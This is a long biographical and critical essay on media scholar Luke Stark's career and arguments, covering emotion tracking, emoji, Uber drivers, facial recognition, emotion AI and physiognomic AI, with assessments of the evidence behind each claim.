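# Luke Stark: career and views on artificial intelligence, from New York University to Western University

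## Doctoral work at New York University and first studies of digital emotion, to 2016

Luke Stark is a Canadian historian and media scholar who teaches at Western University in London, Ontario, and studies how computers came to measure, imitate and manage human feeling. He is known for arguing bluntly that facial recognition has very few appropriate uses, that software cannot read a person's character from a face, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT have more in common with Mickey Mouse than with a human being. People who write about AI cite him partly because of his unusual background. He trained as a historian, wrote his doctorate on the psychology inside phone apps, and then spent time in a corporate AI lab at Microsoft Research in Montreal. Lowey (2025), in *Exploring the impacts of AI on people's lives*, quotes him asking for a debate that sticks to "what AI systems can do and what they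 can't do".

### From history to media studies

Stark earned an honours BA in history and English and an MA in history at the University of Toronto, according to NYU Humanities' *Luke Stark*, a profile from his student years. His CV shows that he helped teach a Toronto course on twentieth-century American diplomacy in 2007–08. By the autumn of 2009 he was at New York University, helping to teach an introduction to media studies. He told Lowey that new technologies had drawn him there, particularly the question of "what kind of human values get built into these tools".

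Scholars in the two disciplines ask different questions about the same object. A diplomatic historian reads a telegram for its contents, while a media scholar asks how the telegram changed diplomacy. The Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan summarized the second approach as "the medium is the message", and Stark still draws on this idea. "Every communication technology, every media technology, reshapes human interaction through its affordances," he told Elshorafa (2024). Affordances are the actions that a design makes easy or hard.

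Stark's department, Media, Culture, and Communication, applied this approach to software well before chatbots made it popular. NYU Steinhardt's list of dissertations includes Xiaochang Li's history of text prediction, which starts with speech recognition research in the 1970s, and Solon Barocas's study of how data mining affects privacy, fairness and autonomy.

Stark's supervisor was Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology who has since moved to Cornell University. She introduced him to values in design, the study of how choices in building a technology favour some human values, such as privacy, over others. For example, a phone app might upload its user's location unless the user finds the right menu and switches that off. Most people will leave the setting as it is, so the default determines their privacy even though the team may never have discussed it. Values in design is also meant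 to guide how new technology is built. In one of Stark's first publications, a 2014 paper, he and Matt Tierney tried to design a cloud storage service around privacy.

One weakness of this way of thinking is that a critic can read a value into a design that its makers never held or its users do not notice. Stark seems aware that good intentions have limits too. He told Elshorafa that a joint project should begin with people sitting down to work out what they value, but that even a broad and fair collaboration doesn't guarantee a good result.

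Two more terms recur through his career. Affective computing is the field that builds computers to detect, simulate or respond to human emotion; Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named it in the 1990s. Emotion AI refers to commercial and research systems that infer feelings from faces, voices, text or body signals. Stark's doctoral work dealt mostly with simpler tools, such as the mood-tracking apps of the early 2010s, which usually relied on users to report their own feelings.

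### The dissertation

Stark finished his doctorate in 2016. He had called the project "Self-Managed Feeling" for years, but the final title is *That Signal Feeling*, and its subtitle includes the phrase "from Smartphones to the 'Anxious Seat'". The anxious seat was a bench at the front of nineteenth-century American revival meetings, where people in distress about their souls sat in full view of the preacher and the congregation. It loosely resembles a mood tracker, since both turn a private state into something other people can look at and act on.

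In *Introduction (at the last minute)*, a message to fellow conference-goers, Stark (2014) said he was looking at how people use self-help books, psychometric tests (questionnaires that turn a trait or a mood into a score) and smartphone apps to "shape subjectivity and support systems of power and labor". According to the abstract at NYU Steinhardt, his sources included newspaper reports, the papers of psychologists and computer scientists, material from the West Coast Computer Faire (a trade show of the late 1970s) and interviews with designers. He also assessed mood-tracking apps directly, using the methods of values in design.

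Stark's central claim is that before a computer can use feelings, someone must sort them into types, such as sad, anxious and calm, and then put them in order, so that today's sadness can be a seven and yesterday's a four. He calls this ordering making feelings "ordinal". A company can then compare one person's scores with a million other people's, which is what he means by "scalable". The numbers then describe moods but also mark some moods, and some people, as better or worse than the rest.

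Users of Moodnotes, an iPhone app of the period, recorded a mood by bending the mouth of a cartoon face up or down. They did not type a number, but the mouth's position is easy to store as one.

Stark's boldest claim is that today's interaction design, the craft of shaping how people use digital products, "would be impossible" without the psychology that first made it possible to order and classify emotions. Archives and interviews are good evidence that designers borrowed from psychologists, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have built the field any other way.

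In *Query*, a message to a mailing list for historians of computing, Stark explained that he had read the core texts of the 1980s that brought cognitive psychology into computer design. He asked for work from the 1980s and 1990s that dealt explicitly with emotion and broke with the picture of the mind as an information processor. He acknowledged that such work might not exist, which would itself shape his argument. If there was little of it, early designers mostly adopted a psychology of thinking, and emotion came in later or indirectly. That would still leave room for the more modest and probably truer claim that designers inherited habits of sorting and scoring from psychology, and that phones made it easy to apply them to feelings all day.

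Stark continued to work on parts of this subject. He published an article on the psychotherapist Albert Ellis in 2017 and one on the politics of mood tracking in 2020, and his book *Reordering Emotion* is under contract with MIT Press.

### Emoji

While still a student, Stark was an intern at Microsoft Research, where Kate Crawford, who studies the politics and ethics of data, was a principal researcher. Together they wrote *The Conservatism of Emoji*, published first as an essay in The New Inquiry in August 2014 and then as a journal article in 2015. They argue that people use emoji to add warmth and irony to text that would otherwise seem flat, while companies use them to keep customers and collect tidy evidence of what those customers feel.

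Much of the case is historical. In 1963, morale was poor at an insurance company in Worcester, Massachusetts, after a merger and job losses. Management turned to an advertising man, Harvey Ball, who doodled a smiling yellow face and earned $240 for the campaign, including $45 for the rights to the image. The company then encouraged staff to smile while talking to clients on the phone. The smiley thus began as a management tool, and Stark and Crawford connect it to what the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild named emotional labour, which means producing or suppressing a feeling because the job requires it, as a flight attendant does.

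Emoji came from a Japanese phone company, NTT Docomo, whose designer Shigetaka Kurita drew a set of icons to give the brand an identity and keep subscribers loyal. Docomo could not copyright them, and rival networks drew their own sets. Customers complained that they couldn't read emoji from other people's phones, and the companies gave up on making money directly from the pictures. After the iPhone reached Japan in 2008, emoji entered Unicode, the computer industry's shared standard for characters, and the Unicode Consortium has controlled the list since.

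Stark and Crawford then identify a second source of profit, in data. In the spring of 2013, Facebook began to let people attach a mood to a status update by choosing it from a menu. A computer has trouble classifying a sentence such as "rough day, though the dog helped," but it can easily record a tap on "sad." Firms that sell sentiment analysis, software that scores text for positive or negative feeling, were working on emoji too. The essay's title refers to the "conservatism" of emoji because, although they give people a lively vocabulary, a standards body and a few platforms control it, and it is much better suited to depicting cocktails and painted nails than to expressing political ideas.

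Stark and Crawford show well how ambiguous a single emoji is. The pile of poo can stand for the thing itself, a bad film, the sender's mood, or little more than "I heard you". The flexibility that makes emoji expressive also makes them poor data, because a firm that counts piles of poo does not know what each one meant. The essay does not resolve this tension. Control from above has also turned out to be less rigid than the essay implies. In 2014 Apple's set contained many white faces and no black ones. After a public outcry, the Consortium added a way to vary skin tone in 2015, though the decision was still the Consortium's.

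The essay is interpretive. Stark and Crawford drew on company history, the technology press and social theory, and also analyzed a Katy Perry video, but they did not survey users or obtain any company's figures. Their sources are enough to establish that firms wanted emotional data in 2014, but not whether emoji gave firms much of it or earned them any money.

### Uber's drivers

The study of Uber has stronger evidence behind it, since Stark and his co-author, Alex Rosenblat, could listen to drivers. Rosenblat was a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, and Microsoft Research's FUSE Labs paid for part of the work. In late 2014 Stark described the project as a study of the working conditions and "affective labor" of drivers in New York City. By the time it was published, it covered drivers across the United States and its main subject was information. In 2015–16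 Stark was also in the first group of fellows at Berkeley's Center for Technology, Society, and Policy, according to *Luke Stark*, a profile by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, followed five online forums for Uber drivers from December 2014 to September 2015. They gathered about 1,350 items, including forum posts and emails between drivers and Uber's support staff, and held long interviews with seven drivers. They also examined the app's design and compared Uber's advertising with what drivers reported. They found several information asymmetries, in which one side of a deal knows something that the other side needs and cannot find out.

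The ride request was the plainest example. Uber gave drivers about 15 seconds to accept one and didn't show them the destination or the fare. "You're driving around blind," said Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, who might travel 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the remaining $4, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before petrol and wear on the car. Drivers who turned down too many requests, or cancelled too many unprofitable trips, risked losing access to the app.

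Uber's surge pricing temporarily raised fares where demand outran the supply of cars. Drivers saw surge zones on a coloured map and drove towards them. But the price depended on the passenger's location, so a driver inside a zone at 3.5 times the normal fare could get a request at 1.5 times. When many drivers converged on a zone, the surge could also disappear before they earned anything from it. Uber used much the same language for measured and predicted demand. When one driver complained that the promised biggest night of the year was dead, a support worker replied that the forecast was "never going to be 100% accurate".

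Passengers rated each trip from one to five stars, and drivers needed an average of about 4.6 to stay on the app, so a four counted against them even though most passengers would think it generous. Some drivers put up signs in the car to explain this. Others handed out bottled water, offered phone chargers, and tried to judge from a passenger's manner whether to chat or keep quiet. Rosenblat and Stark identify this as emotional labour in Hochschild's sense, done for ratings instead of tips. In effect, Uber had passengers do the work of middle managers. Because the app offered no separate way to rate Uber, passengers annoyed with the service could give the driver a lower rating.

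Not all of this counts against Uber. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that hiding the destination can stop drivers from refusing passengers bound for certain neighbourhoods, so the design is hard to reduce to a single value. Sarah, a driver in Seattle, liked that Uber logged every route, because it kept drivers honest. In a survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of drivers named flexibility as a major reason for doing the work. Rosenblat and Stark reply that drivers had this flexibility only at the low basic rates. Working for a guaranteed hourly wage looked much like working a shift, because a driver typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour.

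Rosenblat and Stark warn that people who post on forums may hold stronger opinions, or have had more trouble, than other drivers, and seven interviews cannot correct for that. The study therefore can't show what share of drivers felt misled or how much money they lost. Its evidence about the app's design is much stronger. If Uber hid destinations in the app, it hid them from contented drivers too, and a screenshot from one annoyed driver is decent proof of that. The evidence is weak on Uber's intent, because Rosenblat and Stark could not see inside its pricing system. They say it is unclear whether the company tuned surge pricing to raise drivers' earnings as much as to satisfy passengers.

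In August 2016 Stark made the point about emotional labour in *Harvard Business Review*. By then his work on mood trackers, emoji and star ratings had come to focus on who gains when a company turns feelings into data. Users often get something, such as a mood chart or a warmer text message, while the company gets a record of everyone's feelings and usually chooses the scale for measuring them.

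## Dartmouth College and Microsoft Research Montreal, 2016 to 2020

Stark's first post after his doctorate was a postdoctoral fellowship at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, under the sociologist Denise Anthony. In 2017–18 he was also a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where he stayed on as an affiliate. He was at Dartmouth when Donald Trump won the 2016 election, and he told Lowey that what he saw then made returning to Canada a priority.

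He returned to Canada in 2018 for a second postdoctoral post, at Microsoft Research Montreal. There he joined FATE, Microsoft Research's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. He credits Fernando Diaz, a computer scientist at the lab, with helping him "navigate the vagaries of actually working in an AI research lab". He left for Western University in 2020.

### The scalable subject

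In 2012 Facebook altered the News Feeds of almost 700,000 users to find out whether feelings spread through posts. It held back some posts with negative words from one group, some posts with positive words from another, and random posts from a control group. Users' own posts then became very slightly more positive or negative, matching the posts they saw. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell published the result in June 2014, and many users were furious that nobody had asked their permission.

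In *Algorithmic psychometrics and the scalable subject*, Stark (2018) treats this as the moment when the public noticed a much older partnership between psychology and computing. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who also promoted eugenics, defined psychometrics in 1879 as "the art of imposing measurement and number upon operations of the mind". Stark's "algorithmic psychometrics" is the modern version, in which platforms use techniques from psychology to track, classify and influence their users.

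A 2013 study by Michal Kosinski of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues shows how the measuring works. Volunteers took personality tests through a Facebook quiz app, and the researchers matched their scores with the pages the volunteers had "liked". With enough matches, a researcher can estimate the score of someone who has never taken the test from their likes. The likes predicted race and sexual orientation fairly well, and came close to predicting test scores for openness, one of five standard personality traits. They predicted the other four traits and life satisfaction much less accurately.

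The steering comes partly from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and sees which holds attention better. The tests require no theory of personality. Stark borrows a comparison with a referendum in which nobody tells the voters they are voting.

By 2018 Stark was using "scalable" to mean that a platform can move a person between different kinds of scale. This is more technical than Silicon Valley's "at scale", which means "for a huge number of users". When a woman clicks the sad face under a friend's post, she puts her reaction in a category. Facebook can then count such clicks, rank posts or people by the count, and use the ranking to decide what she sees next. She may also learn which feelings are well received on the site and start to display those. Stark thinks users face a dilemma, because taking part exposes them to the platform's scales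 and staying away can isolate them.

Stark supports his claims about measuring people better than his claims about steering them. He acknowledges that the effect in Facebook's experiment was small, and he quotes the makers of its word-counting software calling such methods "quite crude". He is also sceptical about Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that boasted of helping to elect Trump with personality profiles and later denied having supplied them to the campaign. He considers the campaign's close work with Facebook staff arguably far more decisive.

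Stark replies that a model can have power over people even when it is inaccurate. This is true of credit scores, because a bank may refuse someone a loan based on a mistaken score. The same argument about moods would require evidence that somebody acts on the mood scores and that people change as a result. Stark's paper is a work of history and theory with no new data on this. He does cite a document leaked from Facebook's Australian office in 2017, which suggested that the company had offered advertisers a way to target teenagers by mood. The document is evidence of an attempt to influence teenagers, but it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

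### Cameras at work

Stark, Anthony and Amanda Stanhaus used survey data to study facial recognition, software that turns a face into numbers to identify or classify the person. Their paper, *I Don't Want Someone to Watch Me While I'm Working* (2020), examined whether male and female employees differ in how acceptable they find workplace cameras that use this software.

The data came from a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked people to imagine that someone had stolen belongings from several co-workers, and that the company planned to install cameras with facial recognition to catch the thief. The company could keep the footage as long as it liked and use it to track attendance and performance. According to Pew's *Privacy and Information Sharing*, 54% of adults found this acceptable, 24% did not, and 21% said it would depend.

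Stark and his colleagues found that employed women were 49% less likely than employed men to accept the cameras, according to Royer (2021), in a summary also titled *I Don’t Want Someone to Watch Me While I’m Working*. Men and women did not differ significantly in their views of privacy. Stark and his colleagues suggest that the gap reflects power rather than privacy, because managers are more often men and the people in charge of the cameras may include the men who harass women at work.

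The 49% calls for caution because Pew Research Center analysed the same question and reported no significant difference between men and women. The two results can both be right, since Pew compared all adults, while Stark and his colleagues looked at employees and used a regression, a method that adjusts for other differences between people. Still, a gap that appears only after such choices is less secure than one visible in the raw answers. The survey also sampled only 461 adults, not all of whom had jobs. It predated the #MeToo movement, concerned theft rather than harassment, and did not record people's occupations, so it can't test the explanation about power.

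Doberstein, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Acceptability of Facial Recognition-Enabled Work Surveillance Cameras*, put the same scenario to 3,355 Canadians in March 2020. Of these, 41% were for the cameras, 41% were against and 18% were undecided. Public servants and people over 30 were less willing to accept them. Gender was not among the four factors in the main regression, so this much larger survey did not properly retest Stark's finding.

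### Ethics statements and checklists

By the time Stark reached Montreal, technology companies and research groups were publishing many statements of ethical principles for AI. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Stark studied some of the best-known statements, including those of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies. They wanted to know what their writers had treated as open to debate and what they had taken for granted.

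The writers were willing to debate how to build AI, but they mostly took for granted that someone would build it. They also tended to assume that everyone shares the same ethical concerns and that experts can address them through better design. They scrutinised business decisions much less than design decisions. If a company sold software for predicting which employees are about to quit, principles of this kind might lead its engineers to check that the predictions are as accurate for women as for men, but probably not to ask whether managers should have such predictions at all. A close reading of public statements can show how organisations talk about ethics, but not what they do.

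Stark was meanwhile helping to improve the practice he had criticised. He, Michael Madaio, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for fairness in AI, and published the results in 2020. The practitioners criticised and revised drafts. The final list covers a product from first idea to launch and later updates, with points for the team to consider at each stage, such as whom the system might harm.

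Madaio and his colleagues found that fairness work was often ad hoc and depended on individuals who cared about it, working under pressure to ship the product. A checklist could give these people some backing, because it's easier to raise an awkward question when company procedure requires it. But the practitioners in the study worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. The study did not test whether teams with a checklist build fairer products, and its volunteers probably cared more about fairness than most of their colleagues did.

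A checklist is very similar to the "build it better" remedy that Greene, Hoffmann and Stark had found inadequate. The two papers are compatible, since both attribute the problem largely to how organisations make decisions. But a checklist is useful only for a product that ought to exist, and Stark had already identified one product that he thought should not exist, with very few exceptions.

### Facial recognition as plutonium

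Stark published *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019) in a student magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. He objects that facial recognition systems "attach numerical values to the human face at all", whereas other critics had concentrated on surveillance and errors.

A digital photo is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Leslie (2020) explains in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* that engineers train a neural network on huge collections of labelled photos until it can pick out edges, then eyes and noses, then whole faces. The system can then compare the pattern from a new photo with patterns in a database.

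Stark argues that comparing faces by number reduces each one to a few measurable features and discards everything else about the person. He calls this essentializing, and says that all racism involves some form of it, though not all essentializing is racist. Race is a set of categories that people invented, with no sound basis in biology, and for centuries officials and scientists have kept it alive by measuring bodies and ranking the results. A system that sorts people by their faces, he argues, continues this practice, whatever its makers intend. He uses the sociologist Simone Browne's term "digital epidermalization" for the way such systems impose race on a body.

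Stark cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial systems for classifying gender made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on white men. But he says facial recognition would be "irredeemably discriminatory" even if it mapped every face perfectly.

Stark thinks facial recognition, like plutonium, is toxic because of its structure, so good intentions don't make it safe. He also points out that plutonium has a few specialised uses, such as powering space probes, that justify handling it under tight control. He finds nearly all the supposed benefits of facial recognition too small for the risk. He compares using it for policing to demolishing an office building with a tactical nuclear weapon, and using it to confirm identity online to heating homes with plutonium when other fuels would do. He argues that even seemingly harmless face filters get people used to the technology,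 and that some have been racist, such as FaceApp's "Hot" filter, which lightened people's skin in 2017.

Stark wants a ban for "almost all practical purposes". His example of an exception is a device that helps people with impaired vision, which the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate as it does some health apps. He is also open to other specialised uses under close monitoring.

The step from numbers to race is the weakest part of the argument. A phone that unlocks for its owner checks whether two sets of numbers are close enough. It needs no category for race, and it doesn't rank its owner against anyone else. Stark's argument is much stronger against software that sorts faces by race or gender, or claims to read a person's character, a practice that he and Jevan Hutson later named physiognomic AI. It's a serious objection to those systems, but he applies it to all facial recognition.

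A more convincing case for strict limits in the same essay comes from Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger. They point out that people can't easily hide or change their faces, that governments already hold databases of names and photos, and that cameras are cheap and everywhere. Together, these conditions make it possible to identify almost anyone in public without their knowledge. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of race, and it gets stronger as the software becomes more accurate.

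### The case for regulated use

According to Leslie, defenders of facial recognition point to safer borders, quicker searches for missing children and criminal suspects, and everyday convenience. Microsoft, Stark's employer, was among those who wanted rules rather than a ban. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, called for government regulation and more corporate responsibility. Stark disclosed in his essay that he worked for Microsoft Research and was not speaking for it. He used Smith's position to support his argument, since even a company that sold the technology admitted some of its dangers. In June 2020 Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

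Microsoft gave its fullest defence of regulated use in 2022, after Stark had left, to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Owen Larter of Microsoft said vendors should open their systems to independent testing so that others can check how well they work on different groups. Microsoft also reviewed sensitive sales internally. Matthew Green, a New Democratic MP, asked why the company had stopped such sales in the United States but still judged them case by case in Canada. Larter denied that this was a double standard and said the United States lacked a general privacy law.

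Testing is a good answer to unequal error rates, and outsiders can check the results. But Stark's objection would remain even if every group had the same error rate. Testing also doesn't control how customers use the software. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019) cites a report by Georgetown University researchers which found that US police had uploaded sketches and edited photos to get more matches. A system that does well in a laboratory can still lead to a wrongful arrest if an officer gives it a drawing.

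Stark gives little attention to the drawbacks of a near-total ban. He says other methods can confirm identity just as well, which is plausible for a website login but much less so for finding a missing child in thousands of hours of video. He doesn't compare the methods case by case.

### Limiting collection

Stark kept up the campaign after moving to Western University. In November 2021 he wrote an essay on facial recognition and Canadian youth for a centre at McGill University, and an article in the *National Post* whose headline called the technology "a canary in the coal mine" for young Canadians. That month he also appeared on the TWIML AI podcast to discuss Facebook's decision to give up facial recognition, in the episode *Facebook Abandons Facial Recognition. Should Everyone Else Follow Suit?* (2021).

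By 2025 he was putting more weight on who holds the data. He told Lowey that facial recognition at airport boarding gates was unfair because stressed travellers are formally free to refuse, but almost none will. He also argued that governments should limit the collection of data as well as its use. If someone in power decides to break the law, he said, "they have less power if that data hasn't been collected in the first place".

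This argument is stronger than the one about numbers and race because it requires assuming only that governments sometimes break their own rules. But passport offices and licensing agencies have already collected many of the photos, and they need them for ordinary reasons. For those databases, a limit on collection would have to apply to the next step, when someone converts the photos into searchable patterns.

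Lawmakers have so far mixed the two approaches. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from scraping faces off the internet to build recognition databases, which is a limit on collection. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places to a few serious purposes. Illinois has required companies since 2008 to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. In October 2022, Canada's House committee recommended that police and industry pause their use of the technology unless they had consulted the privacy commissioner or obtained court authorisation, but a bill to replace the country's main privacy law for companies died in January 2025.

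Much of the American debate in 2026 is about the workplace, the subject of Stark's study with Stanhaus and Anthony. In June, Senators Ed Markey and Brian Schatz reintroduced two bills to limit employers' surveillance of workers, and a New York bill would restrict electronic monitoring. A California bill to ban workplace tools that use facial, gait or emotion recognition died in February, but a successor was in progress by August.

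*Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, opposes blanket restrictions of this kind because verifying an employee's identity is different from inferring things about the person. Americans seem to agree that the purpose matters. In a 2023 Pew survey that ITIF cites, 70% opposed using facial recognition to analyse workers' expressions, and tracking attendance was the only workplace use that more people supported than opposed. ITIF also points out that cameras on factory floors often don't identify faces, so an employer could comply with a ban on facial recognition and still watch its workers all day.

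## Western University, Google's grant and the critique of emotion AI, 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Stark became an assistant professor in the Faculty of Information and Media Studies at Western University. Western's *FIMS pleased to welcome two new faculty members* announced his appointment and that of Joanna Redden, who studies how governments use data systems. Stark called the faculty "such a wonderful place to experiment with dynamic, interdisciplinary work". That autumn he taught courses on social media and on AI and human health, according to his CV. Much of his research over the next three years was about emotion AI, and Google nearly funded some of it.

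### The Google grant

In late November 2020 Stark applied for a Google Research Scholar award, an unrestricted grant of up to $60,000 for early-career professors. He applied because he thought Google was building "a really strong, potentially industry-leading ethical AI team", according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN Business report published by KTVZ.

Timnit Gebru, who led that team with Margaret Mitchell, left Google within days. On 2 December she wrote on Twitter that the company had "immediately fired" her over an email to an internal mailing list. In it she complained about Google's lack of diversity and its review of a paper on the risks of ever-larger language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language. Gebru said managers had told her to withdraw the paper from a conference or take her name off it. Google said that she had set conditions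 for staying and that it had accepted her resignation.

Mitchell then criticised the company repeatedly on Twitter. Google fired her in February 2021, citing "multiple violations" of its code of conduct. On the same day, it announced the results of an internal investigation into Gebru's departure.

On 10 March Google offered Stark $60,000 to study how companies were introducing AI that detects emotions. "My first thought was, 'I have to turn it down'," he told CNN Business. He consulted colleagues, who said they would support him either way, and the following Friday he declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell". He told Google that he might work with it in future if its leaders reflected on what they had done and addressed the harm.

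The refusal cost Stark some extra research money but did not endanger his work, because Western funded his department well enough. He said this publicly and added that many people couldn't afford to do the same. He has since led projects with money from Canada's public funder of social science, according to Western University. A Google spokesperson said that the company had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants over 15 years, and that Stark was the first person to turn one down.

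Other researchers protested too. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had taken $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would accept no more. The conference to which Gebru had submitted her paper suspended Google's sponsorship. The money meant little to Google, and it is hard to show that Stark's refusal changed anything there. But his refusal was consistent with his reason for applying, which was the team's reputation.

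In June 2023 Stark published an essay, "Breaking Up (with) AI Ethics", in a special issue of *American Literature* on critical AI, a field in which humanities scholars study the culture and politics of the technology. The title can mean leaving AI ethics or taking it apart. He and Jevan Hutson had criticised the field a year earlier, writing that AI ethics is "meaningless" if organisations won't give up profits to avoid grave moral harms.

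### Theories of emotion inside the software

Stark's main paper on emotion AI, *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, came out in March 2021 at the conference that had just suspended Google's sponsorship. He wrote it with Jesse Hoey, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who builds models of emotion. Stark and Hoey (2021) argue that we should not take computer scientists "at their word" that their models can produce "ground truth about human emotions". Ground truth is the set of answers that engineers treat as correct when they train and test a system.

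If the system has to recognise cats, the ground truth is easy to get, because people can look at a photo and agree that it shows a cat. For emotions, someone must first decide what an emotion is, and then choose something measurable to stand in for it, such as a facial movement, a heart rate or an emoji. Royer (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*, describes the families of theory that Stark and Hoey distinguish:

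- Experiential theories hold that an emotion is a felt state, such as the sinking sensation of dread.
- Evaluative theories hold that it is a kind of judgement about something, so that being afraid of a dog involves taking the dog to be dangerous.
- Motivational theories hold that emotions are inner drives towards a goal. The psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed nine innate ones. In the 1970s Paul Ekman developed this idea into basic emotion theory, which holds that each basic emotion has its own bodily signal, such as a facial expression, that people everywhere can recognise.

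Many philosophers and psychologists combine these views, but most commercial emotion AI relies on basic emotion theory because it is easier to implement. Software can detect anger from a camera image if anger has a standard facial expression, but if anger is a judgement, the software would need information about what the person is angry about.

According to an interview in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, engineers have traditionally hired actors to smile for "happiness" or shout for "anger", then trained software to match the performances to the labels. Software trained this way can score very well on a test made from the same kind of material, but the score measures only how often the software agrees with the labels, not how often it is right about what someone feels. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed the research on faces and concluded that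 nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl.

Hoey's own approach, Bayesian affect control theory or BayesAct, is based on sociology rather than facial expressions. It assumes that people in a culture share roughly the same feelings about roles and actions, for example that doctors are good and powerful and that scolding a patient is unkind. The model estimates how the people in a situation see themselves and each other, and calculates which emotions and actions would fit. It uses probabilities because all of this is uncertain. Developers have used it in devices that help people with dementia through everyday tasks. A reminder to wash one's hands might sound helpful to one person and insulting to a retired surgeon, so it helps if a device can adjust its tone.

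BayesAct also has a theory built in, and it steers users towards what their culture considers normal. *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, warns that a system that describes feelings can also prescribe them, because people adjust themselves to a supposedly objective measure. For example, a call-centre worker who knows that software is scoring her voice for cheerfulness will try to sound cheerful.

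Stark and Hoey are right about any system that outputs the name of an emotion. Their point applies less to software that predicts behaviour. A phone company can predict which callers will hang up, and check the predictions against the calls, without defining anger.

### Physiognomic AI

Stark next wrote *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with Hutson, a technology policy advocate with a law degree. Physiognomy is the old practice of judging character from the face. Stark and Hutson define physiognomic AI as software that infers or ranks people's body composition, protected status (such as race), character, capabilities or future prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics. They find examples in hiring, schools, policing, advertising and dating. The phrenologist Fowler, who judged character from the shape of the skull, recommended his methods for choosing a spouse,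 and some dating companies have used facial recognition to find people with the features a customer likes.

The practice continues. A writer for McGill University's science office photographed himself for an app, which classified him as a bear, "a watchful, steady guardian", and compared his face to those of Dwight Eisenhower and Adele.

Stark and Hutson want American lawmakers to abolish physiognomic AI, and consumer protection law is one of several legal routes they suggest. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, but since 1980 it has mostly had to weigh the harm to consumers against the benefits. Companies would defend their products with accuracy figures, and regulators would have to challenge each one separately. Stark and Hutson therefore want legislatures to declare the practice itself unfair and deceptive. Members of Washington State's House proposed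 this in 2020 for AI profiling in public places and in important decisions about people.

They would also add physiognomic AI to the practices that biometric privacy laws forbid, using Illinois's law as a model. They would use civil rights law to ban it from places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, where it might otherwise help decide who gets in.

Stark and Hutson reject the usual safeguards of consent, transparency and human review. They ask readers to imagine phrenologists measuring skulls with callipers throughout public life, and point out that giving each phrenologist a supervisor would not help. This is a good argument if the inference is worthless, but they must show that first, because consent and review may matter a great deal if the inference has some value.

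Their definition is also too broad to copy into a statute. It would cover a computer typing test, which infers a capability from behaviour, and few people would want to ban that. Stark and Hutson also dismiss assistive uses, comparing them to the phrenologists' good intentions. This is hard to reconcile with Stark's other work, since he had allowed an exception for people with impaired vision in his plutonium essay, and he and Hoey had drawn on aids for people with dementia.

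*Teaching students to stay away from Physiognomic AI* (2021) is a blog post by someone who teaches statistical theory to engineering students. The teacher still considers the methods useful, but decided after reading Stark and Hutson's article to say more in class about where they fail.

### From clues to a verdict on AI

Stark and Hutson say that physiognomic systems predict no better than random number generators. This is wrong about the most notorious example, software that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski tested in 2018 on photos from a dating site. Given photos of one gay man and one straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time, compared with 61% for human judges.

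In *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences*, Stark (2023) makes a better objection to this study. He takes it from a 1979 essay by the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg, which one of Stark's teachers at New York University had shown him. Ginzburg contrasted conjectural science with empirical science. In a conjectural science, an expert infers hidden facts from small clues. The art historian Giovanni Morelli identified painters by how they painted earlobes and fingernails, and Sherlock Holmes reads a stranger's life from ink stains. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. It takes judgement, because each case is different. Ginzburg's model of empirical science is Galileo dropping weights. Anyone can repeat the experiment and get the same result, but only by ignoring whatever makes one object different from another.

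Stark argues that machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, automates conjecture and presents the results as if they were general laws like Galileo's. A card player who reads an opponent's face relies on experience of one person at one table. Software that derives a general rule from millions of faces lacks that judgement. He thinks the rule is not a reliable law either, because a pattern may hold for a population but not for a particular person, and may disappear when society changes.

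The dating-site study illustrates both problems. Kosinski's critics, including Margaret Mitchell, found that gay and straight people tended to differ in things like glasses, make-up, beards and the angle of their selfies. Software that relies on such differences may fail on passport photos, or when fashions change. As for individuals, suppose that a system classifies 80% of gay men and 80% of straight men correctly, and that 5% of men are gay. Out of 1,000 men, it will flag 40 of the 50 gay men and 190 of the 950 straight men, so more than four in five of the men it flags will be straight.

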